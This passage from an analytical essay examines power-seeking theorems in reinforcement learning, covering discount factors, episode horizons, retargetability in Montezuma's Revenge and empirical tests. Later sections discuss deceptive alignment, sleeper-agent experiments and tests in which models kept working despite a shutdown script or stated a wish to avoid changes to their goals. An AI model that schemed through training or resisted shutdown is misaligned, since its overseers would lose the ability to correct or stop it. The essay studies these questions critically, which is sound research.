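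The agent behaved as if the keys were an end in themselves, though they were only a means to reward. Ngo and colleagues expect that networks will more readily learn goals that correlate consistently with reward, and they point out that many real tasks require resources. An agent could therefore learn to value resources for their own sake. If it values holding them now, it will gather them even with a discount factor close to 0. The theorems don't describe this kind of power-seeking, which requires neither a patient agent nor a large number of possible outcomes. It is also narrower, since an agent that values keys has no particular reason to avoid shutdown once it has them all.

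### The discount factor in the training code

Most reinforcement-learning programs contain a setting called γ, and it is tempting to read it as the agent's own discount factor. With policy-gradient methods, the connection is looser than it appears. Let Q be the discounted return that the agent can expect after taking action a_t in state s_t. The correct update for maximizing discounted reward and the one that programmers usually use are, averaged over many episodes:

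correct: Σ γ^t × Q(s_t, a_t) × ∇ ln π(a_t|s_t)

usual: Σ Q(s_t, a_t) × ∇ ln π(a_t|s_t)

The usual policy-gradient update discounts the consequences of each decision, but it gives a decision at step 1,000 as much weight as one at the start. According to *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023), most modern policy-gradient methods leave out the factor γ^t because this makes training more stable and less noisy. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that people have often mistaken the resulting update for the gradient of the discounted objective. Nota and Thomas showed in 2019 that it isn't the gradient of any objective.

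Two small examples show the difference at γ = 0.9. In the first, a button appears at the start and again twenty steps later, and the network has to treat the two occasions alike because it can't tell them apart. Pressing the button gains 1 the first time and loses 3 the second time. In the second, the button appears only at the start, and pressing it gains 1 immediately but loses 2 twenty steps later.

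| | Discounted reward | Usual update | Undiscounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button appears twice | press (+0.64) | don't press (−2) | don't press (−2) |
| Button appears once, with a delayed loss | press (+0.76) | press (+0.76) | don't press (−1) |

The usual update agrees with undiscounted reward in the first example and with discounted reward in the second. When early and late decisions share parameters, what the agent learns late in an episode can change what it does at the start, even though a low γ makes it neglect the distant consequences of each decision. At γ = 0.999, the agent shouldn't press the button in either example under any of the three standards.

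*Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves results that fit both observations. If a policy has separate parameters for each state, early and late decisions can't conflict in this way, and the usual update still reaches the best possible discounted return. For policies in general, including neural networks, the paper bounds the error, and under a smoothness assumption the bound shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. The mismatch therefore matters least at the high discount factors where power-seeking theorems are strongest, and matters more when a designer hopes to keep an agent short-sighted with a low γ.

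Practitioners may not want an agent that discounts. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* says that the discounted objective rarely reflects their goals in tasks that end, and therefore treats the usual policy gradient update as a biased approximation to maximizing undiscounted reward. On this view, γ is a technical setting that makes learning easier.

### Where a policy's horizon comes from

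Some training has no discounting at all, such as the language-model objective mentioned earlier that adds up its penalty over a whole response. The length of the episode then does much of the work of γ. Suppose an agent in the fork example, with one transit state and k final states, receives H rewards after leaving the start, and all of them count equally. Per step, surviving is worth

(1/H) × R(transit) + (1 − 1/H) × (highest reward among the k final states)

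This is the earlier formula with γ = 1 − 1/H, so a ten-step episode gives the same incentives as a discount factor of 0.9, though the match is exact only for a single transit state. With ten transit states, an agent in a ten-step episode never reaches a final state, and with uniform random rewards survival is optimal half the time. At γ = 0.9 with nine final states, it was optimal 64% of the time.

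If training gives a single reward for the state the agent is in when the task ends, the transit states don't count. Any episode long enough to reach the final states then gives the k-to-1 ratio that previously required average reward. An agent trained on whole tasks can therefore have a farsighted agent's incentives within a task, even though no reward in its training depended on what happened after the task.

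The horizon an observer would infer from an agent's behaviour can differ from both the horizon implied by γ and the episode length. With γ = 0, an agent that gets a small reward for every step towards an exit will walk to an exit a hundred steps away, as a patient agent would. Language models can also show long horizons because they first learn to predict text, without reward or discounting, and many of the people who wrote that text had plans lasting years. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of such writers to imitate them.

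They also expect goals to extend beyond the timescale of training. One of their examples is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, so it had apparently learned something more general. Another example is language models that could solve longer versions of a problem than those they were trained on. Training may also favour "follow instructions" over "follow instructions up to a particular time step" because it is a simpler goal.

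The French example doesn't involve time, and solving longer problems shows ability rather than patience. A model can carry out a long calculation even if it wouldn't give up anything now for a later benefit. The simplicity argument is the most relevant of the three, but a network that has learned nothing about what happens after an episode may have no preference about it, and having no preference is also simple.

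Training might also favour farsighted goals through scheming, which Ngo and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A farsighted network that has learned that it is in training can protect a goal its trainers don't want by behaving well until training ends. Training changes the same goal in a short-sighted network, because the network acts on it immediately.

A simple model gives the patience this would take. Suppose acting on the goal is worth 1 per step, but training removes the goal after the first such step. Behaving well for N steps is worth nothing during that time, after which the network can act on its goal forever. Waiting is then better if

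γ^N > 1 − γ

This is the earlier condition for outweighing a biased training process, with N in place of c, so 100 steps of good behaviour again require γ above 0.967. This γ belongs to the learned goal and may be quite different from the one in the training code. Training with γ = 0.5 doesn't directly penalize a goal with γ = 0.99, because the trainers reward only the network's behaviour.

The experimental support for this mechanism is limited. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well when the date suggested training and badly when it suggested deployment. Ordinary safety training later often failed to remove this hidden behaviour from the largest models. But the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a network would develop a farsighted goal of its own.

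### Redirecting a learner in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli ask whether changing the reward would redirect a trained policy. They begin with a program that learns which of five levers has the highest payoff. It mostly pulls the lever with the highest estimated payoff, occasionally tries another, and settles on one after 100 pulls. They prove that, for any given lever, the program has a 4-to-1 tendency to settle on one of the others. Their proof relies on the program having almost certainly tried the best lever, but symmetry would be enough. If the program starts with the same estimate for every lever, swapping two levers' payoffs also swaps its chances of settling on them, so even a poor learner can be redirected.

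The rooms in Montezuma's Revenge lack this symmetry, since every game starts in the same one. The player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards that assign a fixed value to each kind of item in the player's inventory at the end. They ask how likely training is to produce a policy that leaves the first room, and analyze this without training any agents.

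The deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm from 2015, scored zero in this game, which means it never picked up the key in the first room. It needed that key to open a door, and all the other items are in other rooms. DQN therefore receives zero reward and learns the same policy whatever values the designers assign to the items. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that no reward of this kind can redirect it out of the room. It behaves like the stubborn agent in the earlier Pac-Man example.

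Turner and Tadepalli also discuss a learner that can explore three more rooms. They argue that if it stays in the first room, a key must be worth more than a sword, so swapping their values would make it leave to get the sword. But they also say it could end up with both items, which is better than the key alone whenever both have positive values. If the learner finds the best inventory it can reach, it therefore leaves under all such rewards, even without swapping the item values.

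Their numerical result is for an agent that maximizes the value of its final inventory over the whole level. If it stays in the first room, it can finish with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. Swapping the key's value with that of each of the other three items gives three ways to redirect the agent, and so a 3-to-1 tendency to leave.

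The ratio is easiest to see if the agent may keep only one item and all four have different positive values. The key is then the most valuable item in a quarter of the orbit, and one of the other three items is the most valuable in the rest. In the real game the agent can carry several items, which makes leaving the first room even more attractive. This guarantee is much weaker than the earlier one for this game, where every possible screen could have its own reward. Here only four values can be exchanged, so the guaranteed ratio is three, however many screens lie outside the first room.

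Suppose an imperfect learner finds the other rooms in a fraction q of training runs. In those runs it takes the most valuable item, and otherwise it takes the key. If q is below 1/2, staying is more likely than leaving for every assignment of values. Once q passes 1/2, the count of assignments jumps to 3 to 1 in favour of leaving. The average probability of leaving is 3q/4, which rises smoothly with q and is only 0.375 when q is 1/2. A small improvement in exploration can therefore change this count sharply while hardly changing what the trained agents do.

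As in the earlier analysis of this game, the discount factor doesn't affect the maximizer, but it can affect a learner. Suppose a sword is worth 5, a key is worth 2, and the reward comes after 1,000 steps. Discounted to the start, the difference is about 1.1 at γ = 0.999 but only 0.00013 at γ = 0.99. A network whose value estimates are off by 0.01 could learn to prefer the sword at γ = 0.999 but not reliably at γ = 0.99. Here a higher γ makes the learner easier to redirect without changing which outcome is best.

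Some rewards can't redirect any learner. If all items are worth 0, every permutation gives the same reward function, and Turner and Tadepalli expect a learner without a reward signal to stay in the first room. They exclude this case, and in the four-room example they also assume the items have different values.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" speculates that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and gives the example of Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that is good at exploring games with sparse rewards. Both Go-Explore and DQN are now historical examples. A language model starts reinforcement learning with many skills from its earlier training, so it can often reach outcomes that an untrained network would be very unlikely to find by chance. This removes part of the obstacle that kept DQN in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. These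 skills don't determine which outcomes the model will prefer, and if a training process is easy to redirect towards power, it is also easy to redirect away from it.

### Tests of shutdown and power-seeking

Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that the reinforcement-learning agents of the time couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions needed to stay active against their designers' wishes. Researchers have since looked for such behaviour in language models. In a test by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, models worked through a series of questions, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they learned that running it again would start a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later questions.

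Schlatter and colleagues conclude that some leading systems may come to resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be hard to eliminate. Thorstad accepts that this may already be happening, but he thinks that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

A model may also keep answering because it has a task to finish. If its instructions are to give answers and a later message announces a shutdown, it may put the instructions first without placing any value on its own survival. Thorstad therefore distinguishes resistance in general from resistance when both the request to shut down and the reasons for it are clear, which would be much stronger evidence of a problem. Even then, resistance isn't always bad. Turner and Tadepalli mention a robotic mapmaker that we would want to protect itself from deactivation.

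Thorstad breaks the argument from such tests to catastrophe into three claims:

1. Some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
3. Some of them will probably do so even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

The shutdown test is most directly relevant to the first claim. The third claim is far stronger, and Thorstad asks whether the existing evidence is enough to support it. A model that fetches another maths question has not faced a choice with comparable stakes.

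The test can't measure a model's horizon either. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for each further answer and 0 for shutdown. Continuing brings a reward almost at once, so an agent with any discount factor above 0 would continue, whether it is very short-sighted or very patient.

Ngo and colleagues cite two studies of instrumental goals in language models. Pan and colleagues found that, in text-based social games, models trained to maximize the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. This fits the prediction that optimizing for a reward encourages power-seeking. But if gaining power itself scores points in these games, the models could have learned to seek it directly, like the agent that collected keys. Perez and colleagues found that larger models, and models with more training from human feedback, expressed a stronger desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their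 goals. These were statements rather than actions, and a model might make them because its training text contained similar statements by people or about AI.

None of these studies varied a discount factor or a temperature, so none tests the prediction that farsighted agents are more likely to keep their options open. The experiments on entropy rewards described earlier come closer to testing it, because Yu and colleagues compared temperature settings in trained agents and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues varied γ in agents that valued entropy. But the survival bonus would make those agents prolong their episodes even if survival led to only one final state.

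A direct test could use the fork with nine final states. Researchers would train many agents at several discount factors, give each agent its own random rewards, and count how many learn to avoid shutdown. If the agents learn well and the rewards are uniform, the share that avoid shutdown should follow the earlier table, rising from about half near γ = 0 to 86 percent at γ = 0.9. In a second set of agents with only one final state, the share should stay at about half. If it also rose in this second set, something other than the number of options would be leading agents to avoid shutdown.
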